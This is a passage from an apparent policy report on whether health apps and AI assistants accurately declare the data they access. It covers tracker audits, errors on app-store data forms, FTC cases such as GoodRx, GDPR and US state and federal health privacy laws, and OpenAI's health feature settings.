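| | In the app | In the privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | Listed in the manifest | Disclosed |
| Calendar and file storage | Listed in the manifest | Not mentioned |
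| Trackers | 21 in the code, 13 contacted in the test | None named |
| Third-party AI | Could not be seen from the phone | Not mentioned |

Talkie's policy covers its access to the camera and microphone but doesn't explain its access to the calendar or stored files. Someone who checked only the most sensitive permissions would therefore conclude that Talkie is honest. Even checking every permission would reveal nothing about the trackers.

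Eight of the 13 services the app contacted were advertising networks, including those of Google, TikTok and Unity. Refusing the app access to the microphone, camera, calendar and storage would not have prevented these connections, because those permissions do not control which companies an app connects to.

The researchers decrypted Talkie's traffic and saw their made-up phrase sent to Talkie's own servers. They did not report that any advertising network received it, and they did not measure which identifiers each network got. Their evidence shows that Talkie contacted advertisers, but not that advertisers read people's chats.

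### Who receives the data

Talkie is an extreme case, but permissions have the same limit in every app. A user who gives a therapy app access to the microphone allows it to record sound, but the permission doesn't specify who may receive the recording. Third-party code inside an app also runs with the app's own permissions, so the user cannot grant access to the developer and refuse it to a tracker. In the study by Tangari and colleagues, 87% of the data-collecting operations in the apps' code came from third-party libraries, and 56% of the transmissions went to third parties.

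A tracker can also reveal something about a person's health without any sensitive permission. Android gives each phone an advertising identifier that is the same in every app. If a therapy app and a shopping app both contain Facebook's code, Facebook can use the identifier to learn that the shopper uses a therapy app. Georgiou and colleagues found Facebook's code in nine of the 25 apps, and six of them did not name Facebook in their policies.

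When a user links two health services by signing in, records can also pass from one company to the other without Android's permissions applying. Georgiou and colleagues describe a forthcoming study of such links by Girish and colleagues, covering 1,548 health and fitness apps and 11 platforms that connect them, such as Fitbit and Strava. People link hospital portals to AI assistants in much the same way.

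An AI company could therefore publish an accurate list of the data categories its assistant can access and still leave out what many users would most want to know. The list would also need to name who receives the data, which the mental health apps were worst at disclosing. Outsiders would find the recipients hard to check, because an assistant usually runs on the company's servers and a researcher monitoring a phone's traffic sees only the first transfer, from the phone to those servers.

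### Mistake or intent

Georgiou and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence of deliberate misconduct. Developers may add third-party code without checking what it does, copy standard policy wording, or not know the rules. In November 2026 the researchers reported their findings to the developers of all 25 apps. Three replied within four days, and their answers support this caution.

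Noah's developers replied that the app does not use the camera permission in its manifest. Limbic's developers explained that their app never uses the microphone or asks users for it. A third-party customer-support tool had added the permission automatically when they built the app. In these two cases the manifest overstated what the app did, and the policy was more accurate.

Hapday's case was the more serious kind. The developer acknowledged that its policy should have named the outside services that received data.

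Ignorance is a weaker excuse for undisclosed trackers than for unneeded permissions. The companies that make the most common trackers publish what their code collects, and their terms require developers to tell users about it. Google's terms for its analytics service, for example, require a privacy policy that discloses the use of the service. A developer who omits this disclosure has probably broken a contract they accepted, even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone.

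The omission does not seem hard to fix. Hapday updated its policy three days after the researchers wrote. The new version lists the analytics services and AI companies that may receive data, including OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the kinds of data and the reasons for sending it.

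## How accurate developers' own data forms have been

App store data forms are the closest existing thing to a data-access declaration. Apple has required them since December 2020 and Google since July 2022. They are easier to check than privacy policies because developers pick from a fixed list of data types, while policies are free text that auditors have to interpret first. Several research teams have measured how often developers fill in the forms wrongly, and a few have asked developers why.

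### What developers have to fill in

Google's Data safety form lists 38 types of data in 14 categories. For each type that the app collects or shares, the developer chooses from seven purposes, such as analytics or advertising, and states whether users can decline. Each app has one form worldwide, so the developer must declare a data type if any current version collects it in any country. As a result, some users see entries that don't apply to them.

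Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* lists 35 types of data. Developers also state whether they link each type to the user's identity and whether they use it for "tracking", which mainly means combining it with other companies' data to target adverts. Apple's form has no separate section for sharing, and neither company's form names the recipients of the data.

Apple's label, like Google's form, covers only data that leaves the phone, and both companies hold the developer responsible for what third-party code sends. The rules differ in less obvious cases:

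| Situation | Google's form | Apple's label |
|---|---|---|
| The app reads heart rate and processes it only on the phone | Nothing to declare | Nothing to declare |
| The server uses a symptom to answer one request, then discards it | Declare, but users don't see it | Nothing to declare |
| Advertising code in the app sends a device identifier | Declare | Declare |
| An ethics board has approved a health study and participants have consented | Declare | Optional, if there is no tracking |
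| The user types symptoms into a general text box | Declare as messages or other user content | Declare as "Other User Content" |

Google's instructions conflict on whether developers must include short-lived data on the form. In the main text, Google tells developers to include it, but in an answer further down the same page, it tells them they don't need to.

Apple requires a therapy app that asks users about panic attacks to declare health data. A general chatbot whose users bring up panic attacks unprompted needs to declare only "Other User Content", even though its company receives the same information.

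Google and Apple both have rules about inferred data. Google says an app that uses people's photos to determine their ethnicity has to declare both photos and ethnicity. Apple tells developers who work something out on the phone and send only the result to consider that result separately. Both rules depend on the developer knowing about the inference, and Google's covers only data that the developer collects "purposefully".

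Google's exemption for service providers also depends on facts that a developer may not have. An analytics company stops counting as a service provider if it builds advertising profiles from several customers' data, and this profiling happens on the company's own servers. *Fill out Google safety section form*, a guide from the advertising measurement company AppsFlyer, describes the company as solely a service provider. It adds that sending the data on to advertising networks would count as sharing, and leaves each developer to work out whether their settings do this.

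Google's *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form* requires every published app to file a second form, about health, even if only to state that it has no health features. Developers tick features, such as period tracking or medication management, rather than kinds of data, so two apps that tick "Sleep Management" could read very different data. For the data itself, Google relies on the app's privacy policy, which under Google's *Health Content and Services* must cover more than the Data safety section. Google therefore evidently doesn't regard the Data safety form as a complete account of a health app.

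### Two ways to get a form wrong

Suppose a sleep app's form lists eight types of data: name, email address, health info, fitness info, crash logs, device identifiers, contacts and photos. An auditor uses the app and sees it send ten types, only six of which are on the form. The other four are approximate location, purchase history, search history and app interactions.

The omission rate is the share of observed types that the form leaves out, here 4 of the 10, or 40%. The over-declaration rate is the share of declared types that the auditor did not observe, here 2 of the 8, or 25%, because the auditor never saw the app send contacts or photos.

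Omissions mislead people directly, because users read a missing entry as "no". Someone who avoids apps that collect their location might install one whose form fails to declare it. The harm from over-declaration builds up across the store. A developer could reduce the omission rate to zero by declaring all 38 types, but this would raise the over-declaration rate to 28/38, or 74%. If most developers did this, the forms would look alike and nobody could use them to choose between apps.

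Both rates also depend on how thoroughly the auditor tested the app. The sleep app might upload photos only when someone adds a picture to the diary, which the auditor may never have done. If photos were counted, the omission rate would be 4/11 (36%) and the over-declaration rate 1/8 (12.5%). An apparent over-declaration is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than an observed omission.

Most published audits give neither rate. They tend to report the share of apps with at least one error, which counts an app with one omission the same as an app with ten.

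### Forms compared with what apps do

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed audit of Apple's labels, dates from when the labels were less than two years old. It used software to operate each iOS app for three minutes, record what the app sent and infer the purpose of each transfer. Of the 5,102 apps it fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had a label that did not match the test results. Of these, 3,281 sent data that the label left out, with an average of 3.6 omissions each. The label gave the wrong purpose for some data in 1,628 apps, and only some of the purposes in 677.

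The researchers chose apps that used sensitive phone functions or whose label disagreed with their privacy policy, so the 67% is not an estimate for Apple's whole store. But their tool found only about 61% of the errors in apps they had also tested by hand, and about 89% of the errors it reported there were real. Developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as the device model, followed by user and device identifiers and location.

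*Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) examined Google's form using the store pages of 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads. In May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline, only 46.8% had a form. Among 15,000 of the most popular apps whose developers declared no sharing, 42% contained advertising or analytics code. Those apps' forms are suspect but not necessarily wrong, because some of the code may never have run and some of the analytics companies may have qualified as service providers.

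Some developers also appeared to declare too much. More than 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven purposes for every type of data they collected. Among apps with a form, 11.5% declared precise location without having a location permission. Over the year, about 44,000 apps switched from declaring collection to declaring none, and about 45,000 switched the other way. Some of these apps had changed what they did, for example by adding adverts, but many developers were probably correcting mistakes or making new ones.

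*Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) cites the same team's earlier finding that none of the 20 most downloaded apps on Google Play correctly disclosed the data they collected. The companies behind those apps can afford privacy lawyers, so a lack of resources can't be the whole explanation.

Automated tests are much better at detecting technical data than health data. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) captured the traffic of 2,611 Android apps, leaving each app idle for two minutes and then tapping at random for three. The device model appeared in 99.2% of the transmissions that contained personal data. Random taps won't fill in a symptom diary, so this kind of test reveals little about whether an app has truthfully completed the "health info" entry. Auditors would need a method like the one in *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026),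 a study of advertising networks in fertility apps, in which a person entered the same scripted information into every app over eight sessions.

Most recent research on health apps has compared their behavior with documents other than data forms, such as privacy policies. Myers and colleagues are a partial exception, since they tested consent screens, which are also a kind of declaration. Only about 7% of the health apps showed one when first opened, and 1 in 14 of those collected an identifier that the screen had not covered. The researchers looked for only nine technical identifiers, such as the advertising ID, and did not look for medical data.

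### Forms compared with privacy policies

Comparing the form with the developer's own privacy policy takes much less work than running the app, and auditors can do it for thousands of apps. *See No Evil*, a Mozilla Foundation report by Stopper and Caltrider (2023), did it by hand for the 20 most installed free and 20 most installed paid apps on Google Play. It graded 16 of the 40 "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and only six "OK". The other three had no grade, because two hadn't completed the form and one had a policy that didn't cover data collection. TikTok, for example, declared on its form that it shared no data with third parties, but its policy listed third parties that received data.

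A Google spokesperson told The Record, a news site, that the report had confused companies' general privacy policies with what developers declared about one app. That objection is fair in some cases. Minecraft, which received the lowest grade, links to Microsoft's privacy statement for all its products, and a company-wide policy will cover data that a single game never handles. The objection is weaker for TikTok, whose policy is mostly about TikTok.

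Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 6,051 Android apps from August and September 2025. A language model read each policy and recorded which of Google's 14 categories the developer claimed to collect or share. On a test set labelled by hand, about nine in ten of the categories it recorded were correct. The researchers then compared its results with the forms:

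| | Collection | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and form agree | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| In the policy, missing from the form | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| On the form, missing from the policy | 9.5% | 5.0% |

The figures of 23.7% and 26.0% are shares of all possible answers, 14 per app, including the many categories that both documents leave blank. The omission rate would be higher because it counts only the categories in the policy. More than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch.

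The sharing column probably overstates the problem. When a policy contained only a general phrase such as "we may share your information", the researchers assumed it covered every category the app collected. They report that the difference between sharing and collection remained stable under other assumptions. However, Google's exemption for service providers also means that a form and a policy can differ on sharing and both be correct.

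Health and fitness data had fewer mismatches than most other categories. I don't find this very reassuring, because most apps have no health data and match only because both documents leave it blank. Apps for fitness, sleep tracking and wellness were among the 20 types of app with the highest mismatch scores, which give more weight to sensitive data. These apps may be fairly accurate about health data and less accurate about the other data they collect.

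Comparing documents also fails to catch some undeclared data. Of the 3,281 iOS apps that Xiao and colleagues caught sending undeclared data, 2,346 had a label consistent with their privacy policy because both left out the same data. An auditor who read only those documents would have passed these apps. Checking an AI company's declaration against its privacy policy could miss undeclared data in the same way.

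### Why developers get the forms wrong

Many developers don't understand the terms on these forms. In 2022, Li and colleagues studied 12 iOS developers as they filled in Apple's labels and found both over-reporting and under-reporting, which they traced to gaps in knowledge and confusing definitions. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed Android developers about odd entries on their forms and heard similar things. They received 889 usable replies and analyzed 225. One company had ticked the wrong box because its administrator, whose first language wasn't English, did not understand the word "ephemerally".

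Researchers also disagree about what the form's terms mean. Khatun and Bello treat a form that declares sharing but no collection as illogical, and found this on 24% of the apps without a privacy policy. Khandelwal and colleagues consider it possible, because third-party code can send data directly to the company that made the code. Under Google's current instructions, that transfer is both collection and sharing, but passing data to another app on the same phone is sharing without collection. Since even specialists disagree about which forms are valid, developers working alone are likely to make mistakes.

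Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers in 2024. Most felt they knew what data their app collected, but were less confident about matching it to Google's categories. Fifteen (37%) did no categorizing, some because they believed their app collected nothing. The sample is small and partly self-selected, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Developers filling in a declaration for AI systems would have the same difficulty at first, especially with a word as vague as "access", though clear definitions and worked examples could reduce it.

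Third-party code is harder to deal with because the developer didn't write it. Some developers in the email study thought they only had to declare what they collected themselves. Of the developers who wrote in their emails that they collected no data, 41% had declared collection on the form. Some had over-declared, but in other cases the form was probably right and the email wrong, because the form included data collected by advertising code.

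Developers who follow instructions from suppliers of third-party code can still fill in Apple's privacy labels inaccurately. Xiao and colleagues compared 18 popular suppliers' guides to the labels with the traffic their code sent, and found that 14 of the guides were wrong, incomplete or vague. AppsFlyer's guide told developers that it collected only coarse location, while its code was sending exact coordinates. Of 908 apps that contained Facebook's code, 694 didn't declare what it collected. Apple has since introduced signatures and "privacy manifests" for third-party code to make accurate labels easier.

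This cause would apply to AI products in almost the same way. A developer who connects an assistant to other companies' tools would have to rely on those companies' descriptions of what their tools do with the data.

Weak checking makes these errors last longer. Google gave no numbers when Stopper and Caltrider asked how many apps it had reviewed for discrepancies and how many it had acted against. It does check some apps, and one developer showed Khandelwal and colleagues a notice in which Google reported undeclared data leaving the phone and threatened to block updates. But developers reported that Google looks for data missing from the form and ignores excess entries, so one considered it "safe to declare all possible data". Other developers kept changing their answers until Google accepted them.

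A regulator who punishes only omissions will get declarations that list everything, and anyone designing a declaration for AI could easily repeat this bad incentive. An AI company has even more reason to list everything than an app developer, since it can't predict exactly what its model will read.

Users are unlikely to make up for inaccurate forms by checking apps themselves. Apple's App Privacy Report shows people what their apps actually accessed, but focus group participants in *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) found it of limited help.

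Deliberate omission is the hardest cause to measure, because a false form looks the same whether the developer lied or made a mistake. Some cases look more deliberate than others. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that used data for advertising but gave its purpose as "App Functionality" on their labels. Another 169 apps opened the phone's browser and passed it personal data, such as location, which may have allowed them to avoid declaring it under Apple's rules. An app for trade union members sent social security numbers to a company that provides notifications, without mentioning this on its label. The developer can't easily blame third-party code for that omission, because the company receives such details only if the developer writes code to send them.

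Better definitions would not stop developers who lie on their data forms. They would lie on an AI declaration too unless someone could check it against a record of what the system had read and sent.

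## What laws and enforcement cases have required

Proof that a declaration is false matters more if somebody can then act against the company. In the United States, enforcement has mostly fallen to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, because the medical privacy law, HIPAA, binds only healthcare providers, health insurers, claims clearinghouses and their contractors. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* gives the example of a discount app that isn't bound by HIPAA even though it holds the same list of a customer's prescriptions that the law requires a pharmacy to protect. HIPAA usually doesn't protect the copy of a hospital record that a patient sends to an AI assistant either.

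### The GoodRx case

GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs through a website and an app. It told users that it would "never share personal health information with advertisers or other third parties". In February 2023 the US government sued the company for repeatedly breaking this promise. According to MediaPost's *GoodRx Fined For Allegedly Sharing Consumer Data With Ad Platforms*, the complaint alleged that GoodRx shared users' data with Facebook, Google, the advertising firm Criteo, and Branch and Twilio, which supply services to app developers.

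GoodRx shared some of the data through tracking code of the kind researchers keep finding in health apps, and sent some itself. The government alleged that in August 2019 the company compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook, which matched them to user profiles. GoodRx then allegedly targeted those people with health adverts.

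A consumer watchdog revealed in February 2020 that GoodRx was sharing users' health data, according to the FTC announcement that the Culver City Observer reprinted as *FTC Enforcement Action to Bar GoodRx from Sharing Consumers' Sensitive Health Info* (2023). In a settlement three years later, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to permanently stop sharing users' health data for advertising. The FTC had never sought a permanent ban of this kind before, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem* (2023). GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

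The government relied on two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises. The Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies that hold personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about a breach. The FTC counts both theft by hackers and a company's own unauthorised sharing as breaches.

GoodRx paid the $1.5 million for failing to report the sharing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the false promise alone would probably have led to the ban but not the fine.

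The promise still had legal force, although most users had probably never read it. The FTC can prove deception by showing that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decisions, without showing that any customer read it. It could presumably act against a false entry in a data-access declaration on the same basis.

The GoodRx case is weaker evidence that enforcement deters violations. The company's 2022 revenue was about $767 million, so the penalty was less than one day's revenue.

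### Promises in other health cases

In a similar case, settled in May 2023, the FTC alleged that the ovulation-tracking app Premom promised not to share health data without users' consent, then shared it with Google and AppsFlyer through those companies' code in the app. The federal penalty was $100,000.

In the most recent case, filed on 29 July 2026, the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers, which sells prescription treatments online for conditions such as hair loss and depression. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the company promised a "100% online, private, and secure" process and told customers that only its medical providers would access their health information. The FTC alleges that the company nevertheless sent lists of certain customers to advertising platforms, and that trackers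 on its website reported what visitors did there. The recipients included Meta and Snap.

Much of the Hims complaint concerns billing, and the allegations are unproven. The case is still relevant to declarations because, as Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026) points out, the regulators used general consumer protection laws and no health privacy statute. They could therefore bring a similar case under existing law against an AI company that made a false statement about health data.

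### Silence and vague wording

If GoodRx had written only that it "may share information with partners", the statement would have been true, and the government would have found it much harder to prove deception. The FTC can act against half-truths, but it has traditionally treated complete silence as possible unfairness rather than deception. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less, which gives them a reason to keep privacy policies vague. The policies of mental health apps commonly use phrases such as "AI services", which are hard to prove false.

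The breach rule closes part of this gap, because a company can break it without having promised anything. In its 2021 statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices*, the FTC interpreted the rule as covering any health app with the technical capacity to draw information from several sources, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. The rule would therefore seem to cover an AI assistant that takes typed symptoms and can connect to Apple Health. The FTC withdrew the statement in 2026 because, according to its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, rulemaking had superseded it. The withdrawal probably changes little, since the amended rule of 2024 contains much the same interpretation. A company could still argue that users authorised the sharing when they accepted its policy.

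A mandatory declaration with a fixed list of categories would make it riskier for a company to omit a type of data its system can access. If the company left the entry for medications blank, it would in effect be stating that the system cannot access medication data, and the FTC could treat that as a false statement. The company could still tick every box, since deception law is poorly suited to cases where a firm overstates its access.

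### What European privacy law makes companies name

The European Union already requires companies to describe the personal data they hold, under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere:

| | Article 13: data from the person | Article 14: data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
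| Purposes and legal basis | Required | Required |
| Recipients, or categories of recipients | Required | Required |
| How long the company keeps the data | Required | Required |
| Categories of data | Not required | Required |
| Source of the data | Not required | Required |
| Whether the person has to provide the data | Required | Not required |
| Deadline | When the company collects the data | Within a month, or sooner if the company contacts the person or passes the data on |

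The GDPR's separate rules for data collected from a person and data obtained elsewhere make sense for a paper form, because people know what they wrote on it but not what a third party has handed over. An AI assistant receives both kinds of data. Symptoms that a user types in fall under Article 13, so the company doesn't have to list the categories. Records that a hospital sends should fall under Article 14, so the company has to name the categories and the source. The company may skip anything the user already knows, and it could argue that users who linked the hospital themselves know the source.

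Article 14 may also cover inferred data. In a 2024 dispute over Covid certificates, the EU's highest court ruled that the article covers personal data an organisation generates itself. This suggests that a company would have to name the kinds of facts its assistant infers about people, although the court was not considering AI.

The GDPR has no standard list of data categories. One company could write "health data" where another listed laboratory results, medications and diagnoses, so users would struggle to compare them. Companies also usually meet its notice requirements with a general privacy policy, which does not show what the system read on a particular day.

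Article 15 could help with that, because it lets people ask a company what it holds about them, though they have to know that they can ask. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that people who ask are normally entitled to the names of the actual recipients of their data. In a separate case that year, it ruled that a bank customer could learn when, and for what purposes, staff had looked at his data. A log of the records an assistant opened seems comparable, but that case concerned human employees.

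### Washington's health data law

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, is closer to a data-access declaration. It covers consumer health data held by companies outside HIPAA, whatever their size and whether or not they describe themselves as health businesses. An AI company that handles the lab results of someone in Seattle would normally have to comply.

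Such a company must publish a separate policy on consumer health data and link to it from its homepage. The policy has to list:

- the categories of health data the company collects, and the purposes
- the categories of sources
- the categories of health data it shares
- the categories of third parties that receive the data, and the names of any affiliated companies that do

OpenAI's separate health privacy notice is a document of this type.

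The act's definitions suit AI systems unusually well. To "collect" data includes accessing or inferring it, so a company cannot leave out a category just because its assistant read the data without storing it. Health data includes facts that algorithms or machine learning derive from non-health information. If an assistant inferred from someone's shopping that she was pregnant and the company used that conclusion, the act would probably apply.

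A company also may not collect a category of data that its policy omits, or collect data for a new purpose, unless it first discloses the change and gets the person's consent. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026) notes that people can sue over violations through the state's consumer protection law. FTC cases, by contrast, depend on the agency having the time and the will to bring them.

The Washington act still has the GDPR's weakness, because each company words its own categories. A cautious lawyer can write a list that covers almost everything, and the rule against undisclosed categories then restricts very little.

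### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act contains several transparency duties, but none requires an AI company to tell users which of their data its system reads while operating. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. The article's closest requirement is that businesses using AI to recognise emotions tell the people exposed to it that the system is in use, but they do not have to list the data it reads.

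Companies that make general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Users cannot learn anything about their own records from this summary.

For systems the act classes as high-risk, the provider's instructions must specify the input data where appropriate, and the system must log events automatically. These duties are more relevant, but the instructions go to the business that uses the system, and the logs help that business and the regulators, so a patient would see neither by default. Many general-purpose assistants also fall outside the high-risk class. Europeans who want to know what an assistant reads about them therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

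### A federal bill that lost its notices

No US federal law requires most health apps to give notices equivalent to the GDPR's. In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy introduced S. 3097, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, to regulate health data outside HIPAA. The bill would cover any company that decides why and how to process such data. The Senate HELP Committee's summary gives health apps and wearable-device platforms as examples. The bill's wording is broad enough to include an AI company whose assistant reads medical records.

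The *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would have required two plain-language notices. A company that obtained records through a patient's legal right of access would have had to tell the patient, before opening the records, that HIPAA would no longer protect them and which entities might receive them next. A company whose technology generated wellness data, such as step counts, would have had to tell users that HIPAA did not protect the data, and to let them opt out.

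On 30 July 2026 the Senate's health committee voted 22–0 to advance a rewritten version of HIPRA that dropped both notices, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). The notices would have taken effect a year after the bill became law, without any further rules. The new version mostly instructs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write regulations within 18 months. Those regulations could bring back a notice, because they must protect people at least as well as HIPAA does, and HIPAA requires hospitals to give patients a privacy notice.

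The committee strengthened the part of the bill about AI. The original called for non-binding HHS guidance on HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, under which organisations should use or disclose only as much health information as the purpose requires. The new version requires binding regulations. In the wording that Budhraja quotes, these must cover the data used to "operate" an AI model as well as to build and test it. That includes the data a model reads while it answers a user. A rule on that data would resemble least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its task needs.

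How much this would restrain an assistant depends on the exceptions. HIPAA's existing standard does not apply to disclosures the patient formally authorised. If HHS treated the consent a user gives when linking a hospital as such an authorisation, the assistant could read the whole record to answer one question about a blood test.

The bill is still far from becoming law. Its last recorded action was going onto the Senate's calendar on 4 August 2026, according to IFEBP's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. If it passed, only the government could enforce it, and stronger state laws, including Washington's, would remain in force.

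The Petrie-Flom Center's analysis predicts that HHS will write narrow rules, because a federal judge struck down the department's last extension of health privacy in 2025. It also predicts that HHS will copy HIPAA by treating health information as essentially one category, so a fertility log would get the same default protection as a step count. Users would then gain less from a declaration that separated the two.

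More health records are likely to move to apps. A HIPAA update in November 2026 will let patients get their records faster and set rules for sharing them with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

### Three ways disclosure laws fall short

Most AI disclosure laws concern training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines several of them, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. (Shen and Liu's team is different from the one that studied phone permission dialogs.) The paper identifies three gaps, which apply to different degrees to the data an AI system accesses while in use.

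The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and what the law requires companies to publish. People who want to know whether a model trained on their personal information would need a way to query the training data, but existing laws require only general descriptions. The same gap exists when an assistant reads data during use, because a list of categories shows what the assistant can reach but not what it read. This case is much easier to fix, since showing users a log of which of their own records were read exposes very little, while opening a training set would expose trade secrets and other people's data.

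The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen, Liu and colleagues use American food labels as their main example, because advocates of AI disclosure often cite them as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random checks. The FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

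AB 2013 appears no stronger. It names no agency to enforce it, and under the state law that would probably apply, the civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Fines for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. When AB 2013 took effect, OpenAI and Google posted short, general statements, and Google's statement covered everything from advertising to its Gemini models. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen, Liu and colleagues judged that no company's statement was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

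The shortage of enforcement staff would be just as serious for declarations about the data an AI assistant accesses in use, but these would be easier to check than declarations about training data. An outsider can rarely tell from a model's answers what data it trained on, whereas a tester can connect an AI assistant to a source full of invented records and see which ones appear in its answers. The test would miss records that the assistant read but did not mention. The company's servers could log those, and a regulator could demand the logs.

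Companies also have a reason to stay vague under AB 2013, because a full account of their training data could help copyright owners sue, and the likely damages are much larger than the penalty for a poor summary. This incentive is probably weaker for disclosing the data an AI system reads while in use. A company reading records that a user has chosen to link has less to hide, unless it also passes them to advertisers, as the government alleged GoodRx did.

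The impact gap is the possibility that an accurate, well-enforced disclosure changes nothing. People may not understand it, they may have no better product to switch to, and companies may comply in ways that mean little. The studies of phone users suggest that the problem of understanding applies fully to AI declarations. The lack of alternatives is less serious for data access than for model training, because people who don't want an assistant to see their hospital records can decline to link the hospital, whereas people who dislike how every good model was trained have few options.

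Food labeling rules have also led to empty compliance. After the United States required companies to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it, because companies face little risk of a penalty for listing too much. App developers who think it safest to declare every type of data are responding to the same incentive.

### The case for requiring disclosure anyway

To make disclosure laws more useful, Shen, Liu and colleagues recommend that each law have one clear goal, that companies report in a standard format on a common website, and that governments support the journalists, researchers and non-profit groups who can interpret the results. The GoodRx case supports the last point, since a watchdog exposed the data sharing three years before the government acted. If GoodRx had made no promise about sharing data, the watchdog would still have had a troubling story but a much weaker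 legal case to hand to the FTC.

Disclosure duties can also teach companies about their own products. To fill in the list truthfully, a developer has to find out what its suppliers' code does, which some of the mental health app developers evidently had not done before researchers wrote to them. Developers can learn this even if no user reads the list, provided they take the task seriously.

Food labels have also had successes. After the United States required manufacturers to list trans fats on labels from 2006, many reformulated their products, though local bans and lawsuits also contributed. The label probably worked as well as it did because it gave a single number for something scientists agreed was harmful, and because manufacturers had substitutes. "Accesses your medication list" is a less obvious warning, since many users choose the assistant for that access.

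Opponents of disclosure laws often argue that the laws reveal trade secrets, and the AI company xAI has sued to block AB 2013 partly on this ground. The objection has some force for training data, because a competitor could learn from a detailed account of it. It is much weaker for a statement that an assistant can read a user's heart rate and sends it to a named cloud provider.

A more serious objection is that lawmakers may require disclosure instead of setting real limits, because notices cost little. Senators did the opposite with S. 3097, removing the notices and strengthening the limits. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June 2026 other lawmakers proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. A ban also protects people who don't read notices.

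Limits on data access also depend on disclosure, because a regulator cannot judge whether an assistant read more than the minimum necessary without knowing what it read and why. The strongest case may therefore be for detailed disclosure to regulators and a much shorter version for users.

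## What AI assistants declare about data access today

Perhaps the nearest thing to a data-access declaration for an AI assistant is OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). It covers Health in ChatGPT, the feature that connects ChatGPT to medical records and phone health data. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with Washington's health data law and a similar one in Nevada. The company also describes the feature's data access in a help page, a launch announcement and its release notes, and it changed the rules three times in 2026:

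| | January | From 23 July | From 14 September | By 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | A separate health area | Any chat | Any chat | Any chat |
| Does it ask first by default? | No | Yes | Not for new connections | Not for new connections |
| Can OpenAI train on conversations that use the data? | No | No | No | Depends on the user's settings |

### From a separate area to every chat

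In January OpenAI offered the feature, then called ChatGPT Health, to a small group of testers as a separate area within ChatGPT. Health conversations, files and memories stayed there. ChatGPT could bring something from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, into a health conversation, but OpenAI promised that health information and memories would "never flow back". This boundary was stricter than the one phones provide, since an app with permission to read a user's heart rate can use it in any of its features.

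OpenAI removed the boundary in July, when it opened the feature to adults across the United States. It explained that more than 70% of the testers' health-related conversations had taken place outside the health area, which made moving there "an unnecessary step". Someone looking for a recipe may well want ChatGPT to take a food allergy into account. But the figure also means that most of these conversations never had the extra protections, even though ChatGPT was supposed to suggest moving to the health area whenever a health topic came up. The testers ignored the health area even though moving there took only one step, much as phone users ignore permission lists.

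Users still choose on the phone's permission screen which categories to share from Apple Health or Health Connect, but this controls only what the phone copies to OpenAI. After that, ChatGPT can use the data in any conversation where the model judges it relevant and the user's settings allow it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may also send an update without being asked when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the user's health data.

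Users can still get something like the separation that every tester had in January, but they now have to know about the option and set it up. Chats from that period remain in a project whose memories stay within it, and OpenAI suggests creating a similar project to keep health memories separate.

### A default setting that covers reading

For its first seven weeks, the July version asked for permission before using connected health data in an answer. Users could allow this once or always. On 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, new health connections began to follow the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions".

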